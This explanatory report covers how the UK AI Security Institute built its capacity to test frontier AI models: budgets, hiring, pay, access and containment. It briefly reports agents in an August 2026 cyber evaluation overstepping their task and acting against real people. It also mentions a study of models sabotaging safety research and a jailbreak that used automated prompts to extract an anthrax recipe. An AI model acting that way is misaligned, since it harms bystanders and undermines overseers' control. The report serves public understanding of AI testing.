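# How the UK AI Security Institute built its capacity to test advanced AI, and what the US could learn from it

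## What the institute is and what evaluation capacity means

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It tests the most advanced AI models, often before their developers release them. It has more than 100 technical staff, whereas in June 2023 the department employed one researcher with experience of such models. The institute publishes many of its findings and shares others only with certain government agencies and companies.

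The models in question are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. In 2026 these are the newest versions of systems such as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT. There is no fixed list, because the models that qualify change as the technology advances. DSIT acknowledged in the institute's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), that the term was contested, and settled for "the cutting edge of technological advancement". AISI explained in October 2024 that, in practice, it had spent its first year on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones on general-purpose abilities.

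An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The New York Times article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described a safeguard test in London in which four specialists asked a chatbot what they would need to make anthrax. It refused, so they ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a recipe. In one of AISI's capability tests, a model tries to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. AISI's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, also includes an April 2026 study of behaviour, which tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research if they had the chance.

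### Why a government would run its own tests

Developers already test their own models, and they know them better than any outsider does. But DSIT wrote that in 2023 most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, with no common standard of quality, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify them. Companies also have a commercial interest in reassuring results. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, wrote in its first progress report (2023) that without a neutral tester companies risked "marking their own homework". Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, was still using the same image when he spoke to The New York Times in 2026.

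That argument supports any independent tester, though, including a non-profit. Hogarth's team began by working with one, ARC Evals, which had already tested OpenAI and Anthropic models before release. The case for a government tester in particular rests on secrecy. To judge whether a model's advice would really help somebody build a biological weapon, a tester may need classified knowledge, and DSIT argued that only governments could run such evaluations. This argument is strong for weapons and some kinds of hacking, but much weaker for topics such as chatbots' tendency to flatter their users, which AISI also studies and a university could study just as well.

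DSIT's further reason was that ministers have to decide what to do about AI, and they cannot write sensible policy for a technology that nobody on their staff understands. On this view, the researchers are worth having even when they are not testing models.

Even so, a state tester is no better informed than the developer. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models, while AISI claims privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both may be true if companies share some of their methods but withhold the training details. Either way, the government's tests supplement the developer's. When the institute was founded, DSIT said that developers remained responsible for testing their own systems, and that evaluations might neither find the limits of what a model can do nor prove that its safeguards work.

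### From Taskforce to institute

The government announced the Taskforce, then called the Foundation Model Taskforce, in April 2023, and Hogarth began running it in June. Sunak traces the institute to a meeting in Downing Street that year with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He says they told him that the pace of development surprised even them.

On 7 September 2023 the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth called it "a start-up inside government". Its hiring and pace fit that description, but legally it was part of DSIT. The department's most senior civil servant was accountable for its spending, the Treasury's usual controls applied, and Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

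In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where he announced that the Taskforce would become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the Taskforce's researchers, already backed by an initial £100 million, became the institute's first staff. The institute had a narrower job than the Taskforce, which had also been responsible for finding uses for AI in public services and for strengthening the country's AI industry and skills. DSIT kept those two responsibilities as ordinary policy work and gave the institute only the safety research and the evaluations.

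The government changed one word of the name in February 2025, from Safety to Security. How far the work changed with it is easiest to see by comparing lists. The founding paper set four priorities for evaluation:

- abilities that could help someone do harm, such as hacking or weapons-making
- effects on society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy
- the strength of safeguards
- loss of human control over AI systems

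AISI's change of name came with a cut to one of its four priorities and more attention to crime, but most of its programme continued. Bias, discrimination and privacy do not appear among the research areas AISI now gives as examples. Since the change, it has published work on fraud, other crime and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Several of its research areas still concern loss of control, and it has continued to study how chatbots sway political opinions.

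Despite its name, AISI works mostly on harm that AI systems could do to people. In 2023 DSIT called this safety, and defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attacks such as theft. AISI does some of that work too.

AISI remains a directorate, or internal division, of DSIT and has no separate legal existence. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors at the end of November. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer for more than two years, became vice-chair that autumn, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also advises the AI Taskforce, a new unit in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The unit is easy to confuse with the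 2023 Taskforce, especially because its head, Ollie Ilott, also directed the original.

### Not a regulator, a standards body or an auditor

Unlike a regulator, AISI cannot make rules, demand information or punish those who break the rules. DSIT wrote at the start that the institute was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would never certify a system as safe. Its evaluations have no pass mark, and no law obliges a company to hand over a model. AISI can tell a company what it found. When its testers break through a model's safeguards, they report the weakness, and the company tries to fix it and reports back.

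The AI Security Institute (AISI) is less distinct from a standards body than it used to be. Standards bodies publish agreed technical specifications that companies can follow and that customers or laws can require. In September 2026 the prime minister committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the most capable AI systems. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI described its part in this as helping developers work out good practice that might later feed into formal standards, and said it was not trying to impose requirements on anyone.

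Private auditors, which the British government calls "assurance" firms, work for clients, who can show the results to customers. AISI is publicly funded and issues no certificates. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue that AISI should help set the requirements that British assurance firms must meet for sensitive government work, while the UK Accreditation Service certifies the firms. They accept that this would go beyond AISI's remit as a research body and would require a deliberate political decision.

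### The six parts of evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity is the standing ability to carry out tests of this kind. Any ministry with a budget can commission one study from a consultancy, but that doesn't give it a standing ability. In April 2026, AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it, which nobody could do if they had to build the capacity first.

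Evaluation capacity has six parts: money, people, computing power, tests and software, access to models, and containment. Suppose a government wants to know, before a new model is released, whether it can break into a company's network by itself. The government's testers would put the model on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for such tests, and see how far it gets.

| Part | What it covers | The same test without it |
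|---|---|---|
| Money | A budget that outlasts a single project | Nobody builds the range or pays to run it |
| People | Researchers and engineers who can design a test, get a model's best performance and interpret the result | The model fails for some trivial reason and nobody notices |
| Computing power | Enough processing to let the model work for as long as the task needs | The model stops partway and scores too low |
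| Tests and software | The range itself, and the programs that run the model on it and score the attempt | The model has nothing to attack |
| Access to models | A developer's permission and the technical means to use the model, ideally before release | The testers wait until the public has the model too |
| Containment | A sandbox (a closed computing environment), limits on internet use, and live monitoring | The model may attack somebody real |

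Two of these failures happened to AISI in 2026. In September the White House asked the leading American companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount. AISI still had its staff, budget and cyber ranges, but it could not test new models without access to them.

The other failure was in containment. In August AISI reported that AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps, had gone beyond their task during a cyber evaluation and taken sustained action against real people. This time AISI itself paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and it resumed most evaluation work only around the start of October, after tightening its controls (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

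A shortage of computing power is harder to notice, because the test still runs and produces a score. Testers normally set a token budget, a cap on how much text a model may read and write during a task. In 2026 AISI showed that raising this cap changes how capable a model appears and how hard a task it can solve. A falsely low score is arguably worse than no score, because someone may rely on it.

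When AISI describes its own resources, it mentions funding, staff, computing power, access to models and its testing tools, but not containment. The omission may date from when most tests consisted of asking a chatbot questions, which requires far less containment than testing agents with internet access. Funding can pay for computers and, within limits, staff, but it can't buy a company's permission to test a model it has not released.

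### CAISI, the American counterpart

The United States has a similar body. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. According to NIST (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST.

By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That name appears in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the centre wrote with two US security agencies, and heads the centre's official web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name was still in use on 24 November, when the centre asked for public comments on a draft through NIST's *Towards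 Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The older abbreviation, CAISI, still appears on NIST's website in the titles of assessments from earlier in the year.

The third name follows an executive order that told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Open Magazine reported in *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). "SI" in a recent American document therefore usually means AI and does not imply that the system is smarter than people.

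Like AISI, CAISI tests models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The two have worked together since 2024, when they jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

Their instructions differ, though. NIST also tasks CAISI with assessing rival countries' AI systems, helping industry write voluntary standards, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad. AISI's founding paper contains nothing like the last task. NIST describes the evaluations that CAISI leads as unclassified, although the ability to do classified testing seems to be the strongest reason for having a state tester. In practice, the agreements with developers that NIST (2026) announced in May allow testing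 in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the US government can take part.

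## Funding: the first £100 million and the annual budget since

AISI's budget for the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026 was £66 million. DSIT then planned £60 million a year until March 2030, and in October 2026 the Chancellor announced a further £120 million. All of these are plans. What AISI actually spent is much harder to establish, partly because government documents and news stories use four different kinds of figure:

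- money announced, which a minister promises in public, sometimes for several years or several purposes at once
- money allocated, which DSIT sets aside for AISI in a particular year
- money spent, which officials call outturn and can report only after the year ends
- money granted, the part of the spending that goes to researchers outside AISI

Actual spending can differ greatly from the amount allocated. The National Audit Office (2025), which audits government spending, found that DSIT as a whole spent £735.5 million less than its estimate in 2024–25. This underspend was about eleven times AISI's yearly budget. It doesn't show that AISI underspent, but it is a good reason not to treat an allocation as a record of spending.

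### The first £100 million

The initial £100 million was for the whole Taskforce, including work on public services and the AI industry that AISI did not take over. Any money spent on that work did nothing to build evaluation capacity.

In AISI's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology cited the £100 million when it said that Britain was providing more funding for AI safety than any other country. But the paper doesn't break the sum down by the Taskforce's three jobs, so the amount for safety could have been much smaller. It also omits how long the money had to last and how much the Taskforce had already spent.

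DSIT promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding "as an annual amount for the rest of this decade", so the Taskforce must have had a budget for the year ending in March 2025. If the £100 million was split equally over two years, the promise was worth £50 million a year, but this is a guess because DSIT gave no figure. DSIT also made the funding conditional on AISI showing that it still needed that much public money.

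Such a promise does not bind later governments, and Sunak's party lost power eight months after making it. But the Labour government kept funding AISI and plans to do so until March 2030, about as long as Sunak's government had promised. The figure for 2024–25 is missing, and without it we can't tell whether Labour also matched the promised amount.

### From £66 million to £60 million a year

The £66 million is a one-year figure from the research and development allocations that DSIT (2025) published in April 2025. It was less than half of one percent of the department's £13.9 billion research budget. In June, AISI got £240 million in the government's Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets for several years ahead. The longer-term plans that DSIT (2025) published in October divide this into £60 million a year from 2026–27 to 2029–30.

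AISI's budget was due to fall by 9%, from £66 million in 2025–26 to £60 million in 2029–30. DSIT said in a footnote that the money would "maintain current operations", which looks optimistic. At 2% inflation, the cut would be about 16% in real terms, while DSIT expected its research budget as a whole to grow faster than inflation. Tests were also becoming more expensive, at least when testers gave models the larger token budgets that AISI had found to matter.

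In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's website still listed "£66m in funding per financial year", which was the previous year's allocation. Multiplied by four, that figure comes to £264 million, £24 million more than DSIT had planned for the four years.

The £240 million is also easy to count more than once, because three sources report the same money. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it in 2025 as part of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for developing and using AI. The UK government listed it again in a press release on DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget, and DSIT (2026) included it in its annual report and accounts for 2025–26, published in July 2026.

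### The extra £120 million

New funding may offset the planned cut. Four days before the October 2026 Budget, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised AISI "an additional £120 million" without specifying the years it covers. If AISI gets all of it by March 2030, on top of the £240 million, its four-year total will rise by half to £360 million. The annual budget would be £100 million in the last three of those years if the new money were spread evenly across them.

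The Treasury said the money was for both testing new AI systems and developing technical standards, but did not say how much would go to each.

In the same package, *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) lists £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls, and £165 million for biosecurity. Both subjects are close to AISI's work, but the government announced this money separately from AISI's funding.

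| Figure | Made public | Kind of figure | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 2023 | Announced, for the whole Taskforce | Not stated |
| £66 million | April 2025 | Allocated | 2025–26 |
| £240 million | June 2025 | Announced, then allocated at £60 million a year | 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
| £120 million | October 2026 | Announced | Not stated |

### What the accounts show

None of the figures in the table is an amount spent. DSIT's annual report breaks down the £15.5 billion that the department and its public bodies spent in 2025–26, but it has no entry for AISI. The report lists separate public bodies by name, including the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, and a company that provides shared office services, whose entry is £10 million. AISI's budget was several times larger than that, but AISI is part of the core department, which the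 report divides only into broad budget areas, such as "science and research" at £2.5 billion. AISI's spending is included in one of these areas and not shown separately.

Allocations are a poor substitute for figures on actual spending. For 2025–26, DSIT allocated £184 million to ARIA and £668 million to the UK Space Agency, but the accounts show £152 million and £756 million. The comparison is rough because the allocations cover only research and development, while the accounts cover all spending. If AISI's actual spending differed from its allocation by similar proportions, it could have been between about £55 million and £75 million.

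DSIT warned that its multi-year figures were a guide and that actual spending might differ. The department can move money between years, take it from programmes that underspend, and cut back investments that perform poorly. In its budget memorandum for 2026–27, DSIT said allocations might also change during the year as ministers found new uses for unspent money.

The allocation tables also give a single figure per year for AISI. Neither they nor the breakdown of spending in the accounts divides it between pay, computing, contractors and grants. The split matters to any government that wants to copy AISI, because spending £66 million mainly on people would build a very different institution from spending it mainly on computing.

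### Grants

Grants are the only kind of spending for which the AI Security Institute (AISI) has published an amount. It wrote that it was "mobilizing" more than £15 million in grants, but "mobilizing" could include money from partners as well as its own, and AISI gave no dates for the sum.

Figures are public for two grant programmes. AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund supports research on problems such as preventing the misuse of AI. The UK government set a limit of £200,000 per project, so the fund could pay for 25 projects at that amount. The larger Alignment Project supports research into making AI systems reliably do what people intend. According to AISI, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each, with a limit of £1 million per project.

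Other governments, companies and charities also pay into the Alignment Project, so not all of the £27 million came from AISI. The £15 million may already include money for either programme, so the total of the three sums, £47 million, is probably meaningless.

These grants do little directly for evaluation capacity, because they pay outsiders to research problems AISI cares about, such as alignment, and not to test new models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should avoid becoming a research funder, since this could overstretch its technical staff. AISI already funds research, but their concern is reasonable wherever its researchers have to choose and supervise the projects. However, a shared fund pays for more research than AISI's own contribution could, and the people doing it don't have to join the civil service.

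### £660,000 a head

£66 million is at most £660,000 per member of technical staff, since AISI and DSIT both say there are more than 100. The figure would be £550,000 with 120 staff and £440,000 with 150. Under the original plan of £60 million for 2026–27, it is at most £600,000.

This figure is not a salary, or even the full cost of employing somebody, because the calculation divides the whole budget by only some of the staff. The budget also covers the policy, operations and strategy teams, employers' pension and national insurance contributions for all staff, AISI's share of the grants, and whatever it spends on contractors, equipment, software and computing power of its own.

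Grants alone could change the result considerably. If AISI had paid out £15 million in grants from its own budget in a single year, it would have had £51 million left, or £510,000 per technical employee. If it had spread the same grants evenly over three years, the figure would be £610,000, and nobody outside government can say which figure is closer to the truth.

The figure is useful as a rough check on another government's plan. A government that wanted 100 technical staff and the surrounding organisation, but budgeted only £20 million a year, would have less than a third of what AISI had per head and should be able to explain what it was leaving out. The figure is a bad guide to the cost of growth, because hiring the 101st researcher doesn't require another grant programme or policy team and so should cost much less than £660,000.

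### What multi-year money made possible

With several years of funding, a testing body can take on a project that needs two years to produce anything, and tell recruits that the team will probably still exist when the results arrive. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025) welcomed DSIT's plans on similar grounds, noting that they were the first multi-year budget since 2022 and offered more security and a better chance to plan.

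AISI was built before its four-year budget began in April 2026. By then it already had more than 100 technical staff, had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. It did this with the Taskforce's initial money, a one-year allocation for 2025–26, and the conditional promise of 2023.

The promise may have mattered more than its vague wording suggests, because it gave recruits and companies reason to believe, when AISI had only just been founded, that the government intended to keep it going until 2030. This effect can't be measured, because no similar body tried to grow in Britain without such a promise. But the British experience shows that a government can make substantial progress before it has a firm multi-year budget, provided the first sum is large and the money keeps coming.

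The 2025 settlement had the more modest aim of keeping AISI at about its existing size. Even that was less certain than "multi-year funding" implies, because DSIT can move the money. So far, the one large change ministers have announced to AISI's four-year budget is an increase.

### Computing power on other budgets

The £66 million figure for AISI's annual cost leaves out much of its computing power. From the beginning, DSIT planned for AISI to have priority access to the AI Research Resource, a group of publicly funded supercomputers that other researchers also use. In its 2025–26 allocations, DSIT put the money for these machines under UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, rather than AISI. The government has since committed a separate £1 billion to expanding them.

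AISI's budget understates its true cost because it leaves out the computing AISI uses, but the size of the gap is unknown. AISI says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of computing. It shares the machines with other users, so a fair estimate would count only the share it uses. If, for illustration, the machines cost £1.5 billion and last five years, using 1% of them would add £3 million a year, which hardly matters. Using 10% would add £30 million a year and bring AISI's true cost in 2025–26 to about £96 million, before electricity and maintenance.

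Whether AISI's budget includes the supercomputers it uses is mostly an accounting question for the British Treasury, since the public pays for them either way. A country with no public supercomputers to lend would have to buy or rent computing power from the institute's own budget, so £66 million would be too low an estimate of the cost of an institute like AISI.

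## Hiring researchers into the civil service

In May 2026 The New York Times reported that AISI's technical staff, other than senior leaders, could earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. If 100 of them earned that maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million, only 22% of AISI's £66 million budget for 2025–26. But AI companies paid far more, and the newspaper reported that many of AISI's staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages. Someone who gave up $2 million a year for AISI's maximum salary would have taken a 90% pay cut.

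Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report that persuading leading researchers to join had been his hardest problem. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he added. The government also had to change how it hired researchers into the civil service and what it paid them.

### Backing from Downing Street

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT's only frontier AI researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD two months earlier to work for Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary. Hogarth and Rajkumar were recruiting that summer for a team that barely existed.

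The prime minister's support made the offer more credible. Sunak had announced that the leading companies would give the Taskforce deep access to their models, so recruits could hope to do work otherwise possible only inside those companies. His office's data science team helped with computing. He also let Ollie Ilott, who ran the domestic side of his private office, leave to become the Taskforce's director. Ilott had earlier led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team and worked on Brexit. Hogarth, who admitted he was still learning to "speak 'civil service'", wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first report that building the team of officials had mattered as much as building the technical one.

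Another of these officials, Nate Burnikell, had worked on COVID and on the scheme that housed Ukrainian refugees before he became the Taskforce's head of safety, according to his government biography. He later led AISI's research and evaluation teams as a deputy director, so a career civil servant was managing researchers from the AI industry.

Security officials were involved from the start. The Taskforce's advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence and cyber agency, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, alongside AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, took over from Ilott as interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. The institute claims to need classified knowledge, so people with security backgrounds are probably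 as necessary to it as machine-learning experts.

The institute kept its link to Downing Street after Sunak left office. Jade Leung became Keir Starmer's AI adviser in August 2025 and split her time between that job and AISI, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025). Henry de Zoete had been the prime minister's AI adviser until July 2024 and had led the work of setting up the institute, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He returned to the institute as director in August 2026.

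The work appeals to researchers because their technical findings can quickly inform government decisions. Few company researchers get to work on such decisions in their first week, but Geoffrey Irving, who joined from Google DeepMind, recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that the government wanted his help with the wording of the Seoul commitments in his first few days. In those commitments, AI companies promised to identify and manage the risks of their models.

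### Well-known recruits

Four early appointments gave the team its reputation:

- Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, joined as research director in September 2023.
- Jade Leung came from OpenAI in October 2023. She had led its work on the governance of artificial general intelligence, and she became AISI's chief technology officer the following spring.
- Geoffrey Irving had led a safety team at Google DeepMind and, before that, one at OpenAI. AISI announced him as a research director in February 2024 and later made him chief scientist.
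- Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford who had worked with DeepMind since its early days, joined as a research director at the same time, to study AI's effects on society.

Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), the third progress report, describes how this influenced other candidates. In July 2023, a potential recruit told Hogarth that he might get some good people but probably never "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Seven months later, Hogarth announced in the report that Irving was joining, and invited readers who would love to work with the four to apply. He also wrote that AI researchers in California had been privately urging their contacts to join.

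The account is believable, since good researchers do choose jobs partly for their colleagues. But it comes from the man doing the recruiting, and nobody seems to have asked the people who joined later why they did. When Irving explained his own choice in *Why I joined AISI* (2024), he argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced, and didn't mention being drawn by a famous colleague.

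### Exceptions to open competition

A civil service job normally goes to the winner of a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates this, can allow exceptions if the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI came to use these exceptions on a large scale. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. DSIT argued that the team had to start work fast and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills.

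The Commission, as regulator, responded by piloting "class approvals". A department normally needs the Commission's permission each time it wants to fill a senior post without a competition. A class approval covers several appointments of a certain type, before the department has chosen the people. Under the pilot, AISI had to keep to agreed types of role, put candidates through technical and behavioural interviews, and report whom it appointed. It met these conditions, so the Commission expanded the pilot, raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make, and has since extended the method to other organisations.

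The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 appointments across government at the pay or rank of a civil service director or above. Fifteen of them are AISI's, including the heads of testing and of alignment, a chief information security officer and several software engineers. All 15 are temporary appointments of 24 months. The other 18 people are secondees, lent by an outside employer, so AISI was the only body on the list using class approvals to hire senior people directly.

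However, AISI could not have hired its first wave of researchers through class approvals, because it already had 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and approached the Commission only that year. Before then it must have used older routes. One advert from when it was still called the AI Safety Institute lists the contract type as "Temporary (not fair and open)" and offers a loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months.

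The Commission's article also leaves out how long AISI takes to hire someone. Candidates were used to a one-week hiring process, and AISI's may take much longer. According to its careers page, AISI currently asks technical applicants to submit a written statement, take one or two skills tests and attend two to four interviews.

Other civil service rules stayed in place. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, complained of rigid promotion structures and said that name-blind recruitment can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. He also said that slow security clearance keeps out experts who have not lived in Britain for long.

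Clearance may be the most serious of these. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, and the head of its red team, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American. But the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. In an advert for chemical and biological research posts (IT Jobs Watch, *Research Scientist*), AISI asks for people who can get the highest level and warns that this largely restricts the posts to UK nationals. AISI can therefore recruit from only a small part of the world's talent for its work on weapons, where the case for having a state tester is strongest.

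### An allowance on top of the salary

AISI pays its technical staff in two parts, a base salary close to ordinary civil service rates and a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is ordinary pay in all but name. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an AISI job advert, gives the full scale:

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280–£39,280 | £65,000–£75,000 |
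| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505–£52,505 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195–£59,195 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230–£66,230 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

The allowance is larger than the base salary at levels 4 and 7. The older advert for loans and secondments gives the same figures for levels 4 and 6, and the maximum was still £145,000 in May 2026, so AISI has apparently not raised its pay scale to keep up with inflation, let alone with pay at AI companies.

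AISI also pays 28.97% of base salary into a pension. That rate is generous by private-sector standards, but it does not apply to the allowance. At level 7 the contribution is about £20,000, whereas it would be about £42,000 if the rate applied to the whole £145,000.

AISI could in principle afford to pay more, since the maximum pay of 100 people would use only 22% of the budget. Doubling their pay would cost another £14.5 million. A likelier obstacle is what other officials earn. DSIT offered up to £174,000 for a director general to run AI policy, with responsibilities that included AISI (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). A level 7 researcher already earns 83% of that. Paying researchers even a quarter of a $2 million package would give them more than twice the pay of a director general several ranks above them.

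### Secondments, professors and San Francisco

Secondment lets the government borrow people while their employers keep their jobs open. In 2023 the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined on secondment to design tests of AI's social effects. Partner organisations supplied further expertise under contract.

Academics could join without leaving their universities. Gal kept his post at Oxford and Summerfield still runs a laboratory there, while David Krueger, a Cambridge assistant professor, helped for six months and then went back. This suits the civil service because professors have usually already turned down money from AI companies, and they compare AISI's pay with a university's. The drawback is that leaders who also have university jobs have less time to lead AISI's work.

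AISI's attempt to recruit in California seems to have achieved less. In May 2024 it announced that it would open a San Francisco office that summer, partly to reach people who would not move to London. The first hires were to be a research director and a technical team, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. By November 2026 AISI's careers page listed offices in London and six other British towns and cities, including Darlington and Salford, but not in San Francisco. An established office there might have kept Irving, who decided in 2026 to leave and move back to the San Francisco area for family reasons.

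### From one researcher to more than 100

Hogarth at first measured the team in years of experience with frontier AI, added up across its members. AISI later switched to counting people.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | Not given | Over 50 |
| October 2023 | Not given | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Not given |
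| November 2024 | Not given | Not given |
| November 2026 | Over 100 "technical staff" | Not given |

In February 2024 Hogarth set a target of 50 to 60 people by the end of the year. The public record does not show whether AISI met the target. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) put the team at more than 30 in May. Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, published that November, reported that the institute had tested 16 models but did not give the number of staff.

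AISI added about two researchers a month between February and May 2024. At that rate it would have had about 45 by the end of the year. To pass 100 by spring 2026, it must have added roughly three a month over the two years after May, and at that rate it would have had about 53 at the end of 2024. A reasonable guess is that AISI just reached the target or narrowly missed it.

Even the later figures should be read with caution. "Technical staff" may be a wider group than "technical researchers", so some of the apparent growth could come from counting engineers who were previously left out. The total including policy and operations staff is even vaguer. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees, while the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, about a strategist leaving AISI, says it grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. These are consistent only if the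 newspaper counted technical staff alone.

Hogarth called combined experience AISI's "core KPI", its main measure of performance. This made some sense in the summer of 2023, when one person who had trained large models was worth more to the Taskforce than several new graduates, but the measure became much less useful as the team grew.

It is unclear what counts as a year of experience in the 168-year total. Hogarth credited Irving with eight years in machine learning, but Irving, writing the same year, counted ten. If the 168 years belonged to the 23 researchers, they averaged more than seven years each, starting before OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018. Much of the "frontier AI" experience must then have been with older kinds of machine learning. The reports also don't explain whether a professor who came part-time counted in full.

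A bigger problem is that the total years of experience rises even if AISI hires nobody, because 23 researchers who stay for a year add 23 years to it. The total can also hide departures, since one senior hire can offset the loss of several juniors, even if one of them was the only person who knew how a particular test worked. Headcount also hides departures if AISI replaces everyone who leaves. To judge whether a testing body can do its job next year, one would want to know how many of its staff have already run a full round of tests and how many of those are likely to stay, but AISI has published neither number.

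### Departures

Most of the people who built AISI have since left or moved to smaller roles. Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury had both left by February 2024. Hogarth had announced Chowdhury's appointment as a research director only the previous October. Rajkumar left in August 2024, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported. Of the four well-known early recruits, only Summerfield was still a research director in November 2026. The careers page listed Gal and Irving as "former" leaders, and Leung had left her full-time job at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair.

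AISI also changed directors. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Beaumont returned to GCHQ after about a year and de Zoete replaced him, which gave AISI three directors in little more than twelve months. In July 2026, between those changes, the government announced that it would scrap DSIT and move AI policy and dealings with AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT in November.

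Some turnover is built into the way AISI hires. Staff call their time there a "tour of duty", and with a 24-month contract both sides know roughly how long it will last. If everyone in a team of 100 stayed for two years, AISI would have to recruit 50 people a year to stay the same size. The terms of the 15 senior people on the Commission's list end between April and October 2027, and they will leave then unless AISI finds a way to keep them.

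AISI nevertheless had more technical staff after these departures than before most of them, and it can still attract senior people from industry. One of its current research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms. Irving remains an adviser, and he wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways lessened over time because AISI had earned more freedom through good results. He had reason to be positive, since he was leaving on good terms and trying to recruit his successor, but he would probably not have written that if bureaucracy had driven him out.

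I expect the effect of turnover to show first in specialised teams. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's job board had eight entries, including a call for expressions of interest in the research director post.

### The limits of mission

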